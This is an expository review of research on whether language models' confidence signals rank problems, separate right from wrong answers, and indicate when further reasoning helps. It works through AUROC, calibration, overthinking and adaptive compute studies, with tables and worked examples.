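A model's estimates can rank problems usefully even when they are very badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with an estimate for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62%, which would mean about 54 resolved,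 but it resolved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% every time.

Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved four (24%) of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five (7%) of the other 70. Someone with enough computing time for only 17 problems would have done well to follow the ranking. The AUROC could easily be quite different on a new list, because the model resolved only nine problems, two of them with one argument and three with another. The model also made these estimates before attempting any proof, so the result doesn't show that it could tell a sound proof from a faulty one for the same conjecture. Khaitan and colleagues report that its confidence "repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof."

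### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use a small example to distinguish these two abilities. A model answers two questions ten times each. It answers the first correctly nine times, and all ten answers have a certainty score of 1. It answers the second correctly once, and all ten answers have a score of 0.

The twenty answers together include ten right and ten wrong, which makes 100 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In 81 pairs, the right answer comes from the first question and the wrong one from the second, so the score orders them correctly. In 18 pairs, both answers come from the same question and their scores tie, which counts as half. In the last pair, the right answer comes from the second question and the wrong one from the first, so the score orders them incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.9, which would normally count as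 excellent. But the score only identifies the easier question. Within each question, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help choose among the answers.

To test how closely real signals follow this pattern, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from five open models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored each trace with four measures, all averaged over the whole trace: self-certainty, negative entropy, maximum log probability and the logit gap, which is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely.

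They calculated two figures for each measure. The within-question figure is the AUROC among answers to the same question, averaged over the questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The across-question figure is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average certainty. Both figures equal 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows results for the two of the four measures that did best and worst on average.

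| Model | Logit gap, within questions | Logit gap, across questions | Maximum log probability, within questions | Maximum log probability, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |
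| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.528 | 0.659 |

For every model and every measure, certainty was better at distinguishing between questions than between right and wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question figure was between 0.51 and 0.53 on all four measures, so given one right and one wrong trace for the same question, picking the more certain one would succeed barely more often than chance. On the two Qwen models, the logit gap carried some information about which answer was right, while maximum log probability carried none.

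Certainty does better across questions than within them partly because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, and these are easy to tell apart. When Zhou, Zhu and colleagues kept only the questions with mixed results, the average across-question figure for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, while the within-question figure stayed at 0.615. The remaining difference was small enough to be chance, and for Gemma 4-26B the within-question figure was higher. This weakens the claim that certainty is inherently better suited to comparing questions. It matters little for dividing a budget in practice, because real workloads include questions that the model always or never gets right.

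Researchers usually compute AUROC across questions, and pooling many answers to each question hardly changes that. In this study, 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer still came from different questions. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled answers but only 0.58 on pairs from the same question. Podolak and Verma's 0.88 for semantic entropy and the 0.714 for the open conjectures were also computed across questions.

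A signal's usefulness therefore depends on what a decision has to compare. Suppose a company has ten million tokens to divide among 1,000 questions. A signal with an across-question figure of 0.74 helps it choose which questions should get more than the average, even if the signal can't judge an individual answer. But a user with two conflicting answers to one question needs to compare those answers, and with some models the same signal is almost useless for that. Early stopping requires comparing moments within one trace, which neither figure measures directly. Still, if a signal can't tell a right finished answer from a wrong one, there is little reason to expect it to work on unfinished ones.

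### Where in a trace the information lies

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also scored parts of each trace separately. The average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty almost as well as averages over longer stretches, but it barely predicted whether a particular trace would end in a right answer. Most of the evidence of correctness came near the end, and a short stretch of final tokens was sometimes more informative than the whole trace.

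This makes sense if the early part of a trace mostly reflects the question. A model will write less predictable text when it restates an unfamiliar problem and tries out approaches than when it recognizes a standard exercise. All its attempts at a given problem will tend to start similarly and differ later, for example when one overlooks a case. The early signal could help a system decide how much effort a question needs, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use it to decide how many traces to sample. But someone deciding whether to accept an answer has to wait until the model has generated most of the tokens.

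For four of the five models, certainty in the final answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than certainty in the reasoning or the closing summary, but its average AUROC was only 0.633. The answer tokens were never the best part of the trace for comparing questions, so a method that measures certainty only in the answer loses some of the information about difficulty contained in the reasoning.

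### What raises the score besides being right

Models are more certain about digits, symbols and the later pieces of words, by enough to shift the average for a whole trace. The average logit gap was 14.6 for ordinary text tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. In words split into two tokens, it was 15.1 for the first piece and 21.4 for the second. Based on these averages, replacing a fifth of a trace's ordinary text with digits would raise its average gap by about 1.7, whether or not its answer was right.

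Correcting for the mix of tokens helped somewhat. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues averaged the logit gap separately for ordinary text, formatting, symbols and digits, then weighted the four averages equally. The across-question figure rose for all five models, for example from 0.767 to 0.807 for Qwen3-8B. The within-question figure rose for four of them, though only from 0.531 to 0.550 for GPT-OSS-20B. The mix of tokens thus seems to be mainly noise that hides part of the signal. Most of the within-question weakness remains after the correction, so digits and punctuation don't fully explain it.

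### The confident, repeated error

These signals cannot detect some errors. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer to a question, perhaps because it has learned a false fact or always misreads the same condition. Across ten sampled traces, agreement will average about 95%, and all ten will give the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Semantic entropy will be at or near zero. The model will also tend to assign the answer a high probability when writing it, since its reasoning usually leads to that answer.

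Suppose the model has a 95% chance of reaching the right answer on a second question. The agreement and the entropy will look the same as on the first, and the answer probability may too. Agreement and answer probability both describe how concentrated a model's answers are, and the answers to these two questions are equally concentrated, even though the model is usually wrong on the first and usually right on the second. Sampling a thousand traces instead of ten would measure the concentration more precisely but wouldn't help tell the two questions apart.

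Agreement between samples works well for catching errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model drops a carry in a long multiplication, it will probably make a different slip the next time, or none, so the wrong answers scatter and agreement falls. Sampling would also have exposed the model that answered "A" at 100% and "B" at 95%, although either number alone looked reassuring. Agreement fails only when the model repeats the same error, but a user can't tell from ten matching answers whether the model is right or repeating a mistake.

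Better certainty scores may not correct a vote, either. In another example from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, four of five traces give the same wrong answer. The fifth trace is right and has a certainty score of 2, while each wrong one has a score of 1, so the score ranks the traces perfectly. But if the votes are weighted by certainty, the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. The right trace would need a score above 4 to win.

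In their experiments, the most common answer among 256 traces per question was right 78.7% of the time on average. It was therefore wrong on about a fifth of the questions, though the agreement among traces on those questions will have varied from nearly unanimous to a narrow lead. Weighting each trace's vote by its certainty near the end raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

The stated percentage isn't an independent safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol gave most of its wrong answers a confidence of 90 or more, and Fan and colleagues point out that confidently wrong answers pass through the filters meant to catch them. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong might in principle do better, because its labels come from outside the model, but it can work only if the activations differ between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. A check that doesn't depend on the model's certainty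 is more reliable. For Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures, the proof checker Lean accepted or rejected each formal proof regardless of how confident the model was.

A repeated error does little harm to the decision of when to stop. If the model would reach the same wrong answer however long it reasoned, *p* and *q* in the continue-or-stop rule are both close to zero, so more tokens would not help and stopping early is correct. High certainty then leads to the right decision even though the answer is wrong. The harm comes later, when someone takes that certainty as a reason to trust the answer, or not to pass the question to a stronger model or a person who could have corrected it.

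## How certainty changes while a model reasons

The second premise behind "stop when sure, continue when unsure" is that a model's certainty indicates how likely its answer is to be correct even before it finishes reasoning. Studies seem to disagree about this, partly because "longer reasoning" can mean different things. Some researchers interrupt a trace at several points and measure the model's certainty at each one. Others run the same questions with larger and smaller reasoning budgets. A few sort finished traces by length, but models write more on hard questions, so this mostly compares hard questions with easy ones. Interrupted traces are the most direct evidence because a stopping rule is applied partway through a trace.

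### Studies in which reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all of about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions and harder multiple-choice questions, then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

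To see when the improvement happened, the researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence. They used factual questions because accuracy on these barely changes during reasoning, so better confidence estimates could not simply be a side effect of more right answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, answered 70% of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 73% after its full trace. Between those points, its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782 and its expected calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.042. The reasoning models' confidence estimates mostly improved steadily along the trace. Non-reasoning models that wrote out their steps showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

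The gain seems to come from considering alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues removed every detour from this model's traces and kept only the parts that supported the final answer, the calibration error rose to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning at all. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the calibration error to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837, because the model now gave almost every answer a certainty of either 95% or 65%, and these two values separated right answers from wrong ones well. Adding "Wait" to make the models reason past their natural end brought no reliable further gain.

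Podolak and Verma got a similar result by giving R1-32B fixed budgets on 270 questions. With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy by only two points. The researchers cut the reasoning off when the budget ran out, so many of these readings come from unfinished reasoning, as the second premise requires. The stated confidence was still far from being a probability. It averaged about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones, so a threshold of 75% would probably accept many errors.

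Both studies calculated AUROC across questions, so they don't show that a model's confidence changes when its answer changes from wrong to right. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the same correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, each time they interrupted it. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. These changes are reasonable, but a threshold rule might have stopped the reasoning at one point and let it continue at another, even though the answer was the same.

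### Studies that report harm

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), reports the opposite effect. The researchers took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings on a scale from "low confidence" to "very high confidence". They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The guessed labels were 6% too confident on average without reasoning and 21.3% too confident at 384 tokens. On a second set, in which the model guessed how firmly experts classify substances as causing cancer, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

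These figures measure how well a model guesses experts' confidence, not how sure the model is of its own guess. A model could be certain, and right, that the IPCC has low confidence in a statement. The result therefore has little bearing on whether a model's certainty can be used to decide when it should stop reasoning. It does suggest that long reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence, particularly since the same model reached 88.3% when it could search the web.

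In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model not trained for long reasoning, on 47 trick questions, such as how long a frog takes to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning, from a direct answer to a full solution with checks, and a follow-up prompt asked the model how confident it was in its answer, from 0 to 1. They conclude that calibration does not improve steadily with more reasoning and is worst with a brief chain of thought. The table shows their results, with average confidence calculated by adding the reported gap to the accuracy.

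| Reasoning requested | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Gap between them (points) | Reported calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 95.4 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Light | 73.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 65.3 | 98.9 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Heavy | 73.9 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The last column can't be right, because expected calibration error is an average of absolute gaps and so can never be smaller than the overall gap:

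$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\big|\;\ge\;\Big|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)\Big|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Without reasoning, the error must therefore be at least 49.3 points, but the paper reports 4.4. The gap halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning. Medium reasoning did worse than light reasoning, but each prompt had only about 40 to 50 usable answers. The researchers could read both an answer and a confidence in only 42% of all responses, and a model may be more likely to leave out its confidence when it is unsure.

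In the study, Llama's confidence stayed between 95% and 99% while its accuracy ranged from 46% to 74%, so the improvement in calibration came entirely from better answers.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) sorted finished traces by length on two sets of difficult science and general questions. Longer traces had lower accuracy and also lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Beyond 10,000 tokens, calibration error rose modestly in the smaller models. If the long traces came from harder questions, a useful confidence signal should be lower for them, and the rise in error means only that the smaller models' confidence didn't fall enough.

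### Task or training

Most of the conflict between the studies disappears when we compare what they measured. Lacombe and colleagues scored a different quantity from the others, and the gap that Hiremath and Hiremath report is in the opposite direction from the one their title suggests. The remaining difference is that stated confidence improves during reasoning in models that explore alternatives, but stays high throughout in models that write a single sequence of steps.

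Training matters here mainly because it produces that exploring behavior. Yoon and colleagues gave the non-reasoning model GLM-4 three examples of exploratory reasoning to imitate. On the trivia questions, its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029, with no change to its weights. They also compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, which should be the cleanest test, but the result deserves little weight. The published figures for the thinking mode match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimals on every set of questions, which looks like a copying error.

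Training can also change *where* in a trace certainty is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same math problems in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the copy learned to imitate correct traces written by a larger model.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the copy wrote its own traces and got a reward when the answer was right.
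- **On-policy distillation:** the copy wrote its own traces, and the larger model supplied a target for every token.

They then tracked token-level certainty through traces on the 2024 AIME competition. In the fine-tuned copy, correct traces had higher certainty than wrong ones nearly all the way through. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, correct and wrong traces had similar certainty for roughly the first fifth, then separated. In the distilled copy, correct traces had higher certainty early on, but wrong traces had higher certainty after about 60% of the trace.

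A certainty threshold that works for one of these copies would therefore do harm in another. Before any reasoning, certainty ranked solved problems above unsolved ones with an average AUROC of 0.644 in the distilled copy and 0.320 in the reinforcement-learning copy, which is worse than guessing. When Li and colleagues used certainty to discard weak traces on AIME 2025, with 30% of the full token budget, ignoring the late part of each trace raised the distilled copy's accuracy from 23.5% to 26.7%. However, they defined position as a share of the finished trace. A live system can't know how long a trace will be, so it would have to estimate when to stop trusting the signal. The results also come from one small model on math problems, and stated confidence might behave differently.

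*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports results from sliding a 64-token window along finished traces on math and general-knowledge questions. As in the experiments of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, most of the evidence of correctness was near the end, where stopping early would save little reasoning.

A rise in certainty during reasoning does not reliably show that a model's answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked how likely Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images, was to give its final answer at each point in its reasoning on visual math problems. The probability rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong, which is a problem for any rule that stops reasoning once certainty has risen. Right answers could still have started at a higher probability, since the result covers only the rise. Training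 may help. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to state its confidence before and after reasoning, its confidence increased more on questions it got right.

### What happens at the first error

Unlike these studies, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) looks at the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) made 15,200 attempts at school and competition math problems. After every step, they stated as percentages how certain they were that the step was right and that they were "on track", meaning that every step so far was right.

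Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first error in each solution, without seeing the percentages. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions that people had already marked. Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that each error was one the model could have avoided. This left 2,017 solutions with an error.

| Model | "On track" confidence at the first error (%) | Errors where it fell by 10 points or more (%) | AUROC among steps at the same position |
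|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 1.6 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 8.7 | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.500 |

The models' confidence barely changed when they made mistakes. In solutions without errors, "on track" confidence averaged between 95.5% and 100%, almost the same as at the moment of a first error. Even Llama's occasional drops were an unreliable sign of a mistake, because drops of that size also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

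The last column compares only steps with the same number, such as third steps with other third steps. Theron counted every step after the first error as off track, so late steps were labeled off track more often than early ones. The step number alone predicted which steps were off track with an AUROC of 0.692 to 0.739. Any signal that merely drifts downward as a solution gets longer would therefore look informative if all steps were pooled.

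The "on track" figures also didn't reflect how the risk of error builds up over several steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. But the models gave nearly the same number for the whole solution as for the latest step. Theron also tested whether confidence rebounds unusually fast after a drop at an error, which would hide the error from a later check. The test found no sign of this, but it covered only 117 drops.

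### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that keeps its mistakes might not notice them, or might notice them but be unable to fix them. To separate these possibilities, Theron cut solutions right after the first wrong step, replaced the model's two percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue with no hint about what was wrong. The 10% figure, which signalled doubt, raised the share of solutions that ended in a correct answer in all four models: from 21.2% to 27.5% in Qwen, from 10.6% to 20.8% in Llama, from 4.7% to 8.4% in Mistral and from 2.0% to 24.5% in Phi-4.

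In other runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever "on track" confidence was below 50%. Theron then placed the same tags after *correct* steps to test the effect of false doubt. The table gives the results with this instruction. The last column is the minimum share of alarms that must be genuine for inserting doubt to help more than it harms.

| Model | Errors corrected, 95% tag → 10% tag | Correct solutions kept, 95% tag → 10% tag | Genuine alarms needed |
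|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 21% |

In Llama, a low tag gained 15.9 points at an error and lost 22.8 at a correct step. Low tags therefore help on average only if more than 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%, of them are placed at errors. The Phi-4 figures are much less certain than the others because only 25 problems met the selection rule for that model, and its loss on correct steps could be due to chance. The calculation also covers only a single tag per solution. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would flag at least one of them in 23% of solutions before an error at step six.

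The low number made the models reconsider about equally often whether the step was wrong or correct. Under the same instruction, Llama went back over its work in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a correct one, and Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of continuations in both cases. Reconsidering helped when there was an error and did harm when there wasn't. So these models can respond to doubt, but the percentages they state don't place it on the right steps.

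The models also had limited success at repairing mistakes. Even when Theron added a sentence naming the faulty step, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions with planted mistakes followed by corrections. The models often caught a mistake of their own and then made it again. For a stopping rule, this means that even a drop in certainty at the faulty step would not guarantee that further reasoning helps.

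The models may still detect their errors internally and only fail to report them. Theron did not compare the stated percentages with token probabilities, or ask the models to judge the same steps in a separate prompt. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models' internal states contain some information about their errors. Probes trained on plain arithmetic flagged 200 steps in school math problems, and 178 of them were real errors. Prompting the model again at the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of these errors and left the 22 correct steps intact. The probes therefore detected errors well, but the model corrected few of them, which is the reverse of Theron's result for stated confidence.

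It may also matter whose text contains the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same mistake either in the model's own output or in a user's message, to separate missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. In one example, a model whose own answer to 1 + 1 had been set to 3 ended its turn without correcting it. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models recovered from planted errors without help more often than many researchers expected, although they also commonly missed simple ones. In Theron's data, 231 of the 2,017 flawed solutions still reached the right answer, perhaps in some cases because two errors canceled out.

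Theron tested models with 7 to 15 billion parameters and no training for long reasoning, on problems with short solutions. Reasoning models often reconsider without being told to, so their reasoning may already contain some of the doubt that Theron had to insert. Hosseini and colleagues took readings just before each "Wait" in 480 traces by a Nemotron reasoning model on AIME 2024, and did find trial-answer confidence informative there. Their study differs from Theron's in the model, the signal and the difficulty of the problems, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. They also pooled readings from 30 problems, and some of the pattern may arise because confidence was high throughout on easy problems.

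## Whether low certainty means more reasoning will help

The third premise behind "stop when sure, continue when unsure" is that low certainty identifies the questions on which more reasoning helps. Suppose again that a trial answer has a 40% chance of being right, this time on each of three questions. Another 2,000 tokens would change that chance to 90% on the first question, 42% on the second and 30% on the third. A rule based only on certainty would treat the three questions alike, so the model would use another 6,000 tokens and average 1.62 right answers. If it continued only on the first question, it would use another 2,000 tokens and average 1.70.

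Hosseini and colleagues define the value of further reasoning at a single moment *t* in a trace as the correctness of the final answer minus that of the current one:

$$U_t=\mathbf{1}[a_{\text{final}}\text{ is correct}]-\mathbf{1}[a_t\text{ is correct}]$$

where *aₜ* is the trial answer at that moment. *U* is 1 if further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the *q* − *p* of the continue-or-stop rule, and it has two parts. If *r* is the chance that further reasoning repairs a wrong answer, and *l* the chance that it loses a right one, then

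$$q-p=(1-p)\,r-p\,l$$

Even a perfect certainty signal gives only *p*. In the example, *p* is 0.4 for every question, but *r* and *l* differ. On the first question, more reasoning might repair five in six of the model's wrong answers and lose none of its right ones, which would raise accuracy by 50 points. On the third, it might repair no wrong answers and lose a quarter of the right ones, which would lower accuracy by 10 points.

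### Four cases

When a model is highly certain of a correct answer, more reasoning can hardly improve the answer and may replace it with a wrong one. The model should therefore stop, and a certainty threshold makes it do so.

A threshold also stops the reasoning when the model is sure but wrong. That does no harm if the model would have repeated its mistake anyway, but sometimes a later check would have caught it. Zhou and colleagues created such a situation at 90 points where a small reasoning model had the right answer. They inserted a sentence into the trace claiming that the model had made an error and that the correct answer was a different, wrong number. The model was right 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards and 94% of the time when allowed to continue, about as often as without the false claim. A rule based only on the trial answer might have stopped the model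 before it recovered.

The premise describes the third case, in which the model is unsure about a question it can solve. The rule has the model keep reasoning, and the extra tokens help.

In the fourth case, the model is unsure because the question is beyond its ability, and the rule wastes tokens by continuing. Such questions can be very common. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model had no measurable chance of success on half of the problems in one programming set and 5% of those in a math set.

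Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026) report counts in *AERA* that give both *r* and *l*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 198 graduate-level science questions many times each, and checked the combined answer at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, for a total of 792 doublings. The answer was wrong before 528 of these, and doubling corrected it in 42 (8%). It was right before the other 264, and doubling made it wrong in 14 (5%). In six of those 14 cases, agreement among the samples rose as the answer went from right to wrong, so greater certainty did not always mean a better answer. The average gain was 3.5 percentage points per doubling. These figures describe extra samples rather than longer traces, but *r* and *l* are calculated the same way for both.

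### The gain at different levels of certainty

Hosseini and colleagues also measured *U* at each "Wait" in their 480 Nemotron traces. They sorted these moments by trial-answer confidence into equal groups of about 1,700 and averaged *U* in each. The expected gain from further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose, and on average it was small once confidence was high. Yet after first reaching a confidence of 0.95, the model generated a median of 1,766 more tokens, and many traces continued for more than 10,000.

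This supports the premise on average. Part of the result was inevitable, because trial answers were more often right at high confidence and a right answer can't improve. The gain at low confidence is more informative, because there might have been none if the unsure moments had mostly come from problems the model couldn't solve.

Knowing the average gain isn't enough to decide whether to continue reasoning on a single question. Suppose 100 low-confidence moments have an average gain of 30 points. Since *U* can only be −1, 0 or 1, further reasoning might have corrected 35 wrong answers, turned 5 right answers wrong and made no difference to the other 60. Continuing every time is a good policy if the extra tokens matter little, but it wastes them in 60 cases and loses a right answer in 5. Confidence alone can't be used to identify the 35 cases where continuing helps.

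The groups are also less informative than their size suggests. Nemotron wrote "Wait" more than 20 times per trace on average, and all the moments in one trace share the same final answer. Much of a low-confidence group could therefore come from a few problems on which the model stayed unsure for a long time. And *U* covers everything up to the end of the trace, regardless of length, while the continue-or-stop rule also depends on the number of tokens.

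*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) tested more directly whether reasoning helps when certainty is low. It tried four confidence measures, turning reasoning on only when the model's direct answer had low confidence. The measures did better than turning reasoning on at random, but which of them worked varied with the model and the set of questions.

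The length of ordinary traces is a poor guide to how much more reasoning will help. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, ranked the traces of two Qwen models by the share of tokens with a log probability above the trace's own average. Traces in the lowest quarter used more than twice as many tokens as those in the highest, and were right less often. Hard questions may explain why these traces were both hesitant and long, a problem shared by other comparisons by length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by assigning reasoning budgets at random and comparing accuracy on the same question at each budget. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the later tokens contribute little.

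### Harmful overthinking

More reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and keeps it while reasoning on, from harmful overthinking, in which it reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. To find where a model first reached the right answer, they cut each reasoning trace at every line break and made the model answer at each cut.

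Qwen3 answered 55.8% of the GPQA science questions correctly with its full reasoning traces. Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised this to 77.9%. On the AIME 2025 problems, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%. The differences, 22 and 33 percentage points, are the shares of questions on which the model reached a right answer but didn't end with one. The AIME result looks fragile, though, because all of Qwen3's percentages there are multiples of one twelfth and so may come from as few as twelve problems.

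These gains depend on hindsight, and the method also counts lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among four options would be right at least once in ten checks 94% of the time, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 lines. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains. In tests of models that also read images, Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones, although lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions. They also give examples in which further reasoning clearly leads a model to abandon a correct answer. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

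Zhou and colleagues measured the same thing differently and got a much smaller figure. They forced a trial answer every 512 tokens, took the first right answer within 2,048 tokens, and ran four fresh continuations from that point. They did this at 379 points, chosen without regard to how the original trace ended. Continuing from a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer. Stopping at the best possible points, chosen using the answer key, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 for one with 7 billion, while saving 39% of the tokens.

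The two studies used different models and questions, and checking at every line gives a trace many more chances to be right by accident. Zhou's figure is the better estimate of what a stopping rule could recover on ordinary competition problems, because fresh continuations show what usually happens from a given point instead of what happened once. It may be too low for harder problems and longer traces, although the rate of lost answers was similar on a harder set and with a budget of 16,384 tokens. If the figure holds, the main benefit of stopping early is saving tokens, and any gain in accuracy is small.

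Caldarella and colleagues also report that the chance of a trace's answer still being right fell to about 20% roughly 100 lines after its first right answer. Most traces in those tests were much shorter than that. Those still running 100 lines later were probably the ones where the model was struggling, so the fall is weak evidence of how continuing affects a typical trace.

Traces that lose an early right answer cluster in particular problems. In repeated runs on 367 problems, Zhou and colleagues found that ten problems produced 40% of these traces. A system that could recognize such problems could identify where further reasoning risks losing a right answer. Shortening all traces is a poor substitute. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five lines, the average length fell by half, but the share of questions with a lost right answer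 rose from 10% to 18%, perhaps because the model no longer had time to recover it.

### Predicting the gain itself

If certainty is an unreliable guide to how much more reasoning will help, a model can instead be trained to predict the gain. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) appended the question "Would you do better if you started over?" to Llama 3.1 8B's answers and measured the probability that the model would reply "No". They could ask this partway through an answer as well as at the end. To train the model, they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and scored them with a reward model, a separate model that rates the quality of answers. The correct reply was "No" if an answer scored at least as high as the other in its pair, and "Yes" otherwise.

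When every attempt at a question fails about equally badly, the answers tie. Because ties count as "No", the model learns to predict that starting over won't help. A certainty signal would stay low on the same question and keep triggering more attempts.

On school math problems, the model was right 84.2% of the time with a single answer and 91.0% when it chose the best of sixteen. When it sampled again only if it expected to do better, it reached 89.2% with an average of 1.2 answers, which is 74% of the improvement it got from sixteen. Some of this may come from a second change, since the first answer in this setup always used the most likely token at each step. The reward model was better than the trained Llama at picking the best of sixteen answers, but when Manvi, Singh and Ermon used its score to decide whether to sample again, it did little better than chance. A model can therefore be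 good at judging answers without being good at judging whether another attempt would improve on them.

Damani and colleagues make their prediction before the model has written anything. A small network reads the model's internal representation of the question and estimates how much each additional attempt would add. When a checker can recognize a right answer, this follows from the chance *s* that a single attempt succeeds. Attempt number *j* helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds

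$$\Delta_j=s(1-s)^{j-1}$$

An easy question with *s* = 0.9 gains 9 percentage points from a second attempt and 0.9 from a third, while a question with *s* = 0.4 gains 24 points from a second attempt. The system repeatedly gives the next attempt to whichever question would gain most from it. On math problems, when budgets were moderate or large, this matched the success rate of giving every question the same budget and used 25–50% less computation.

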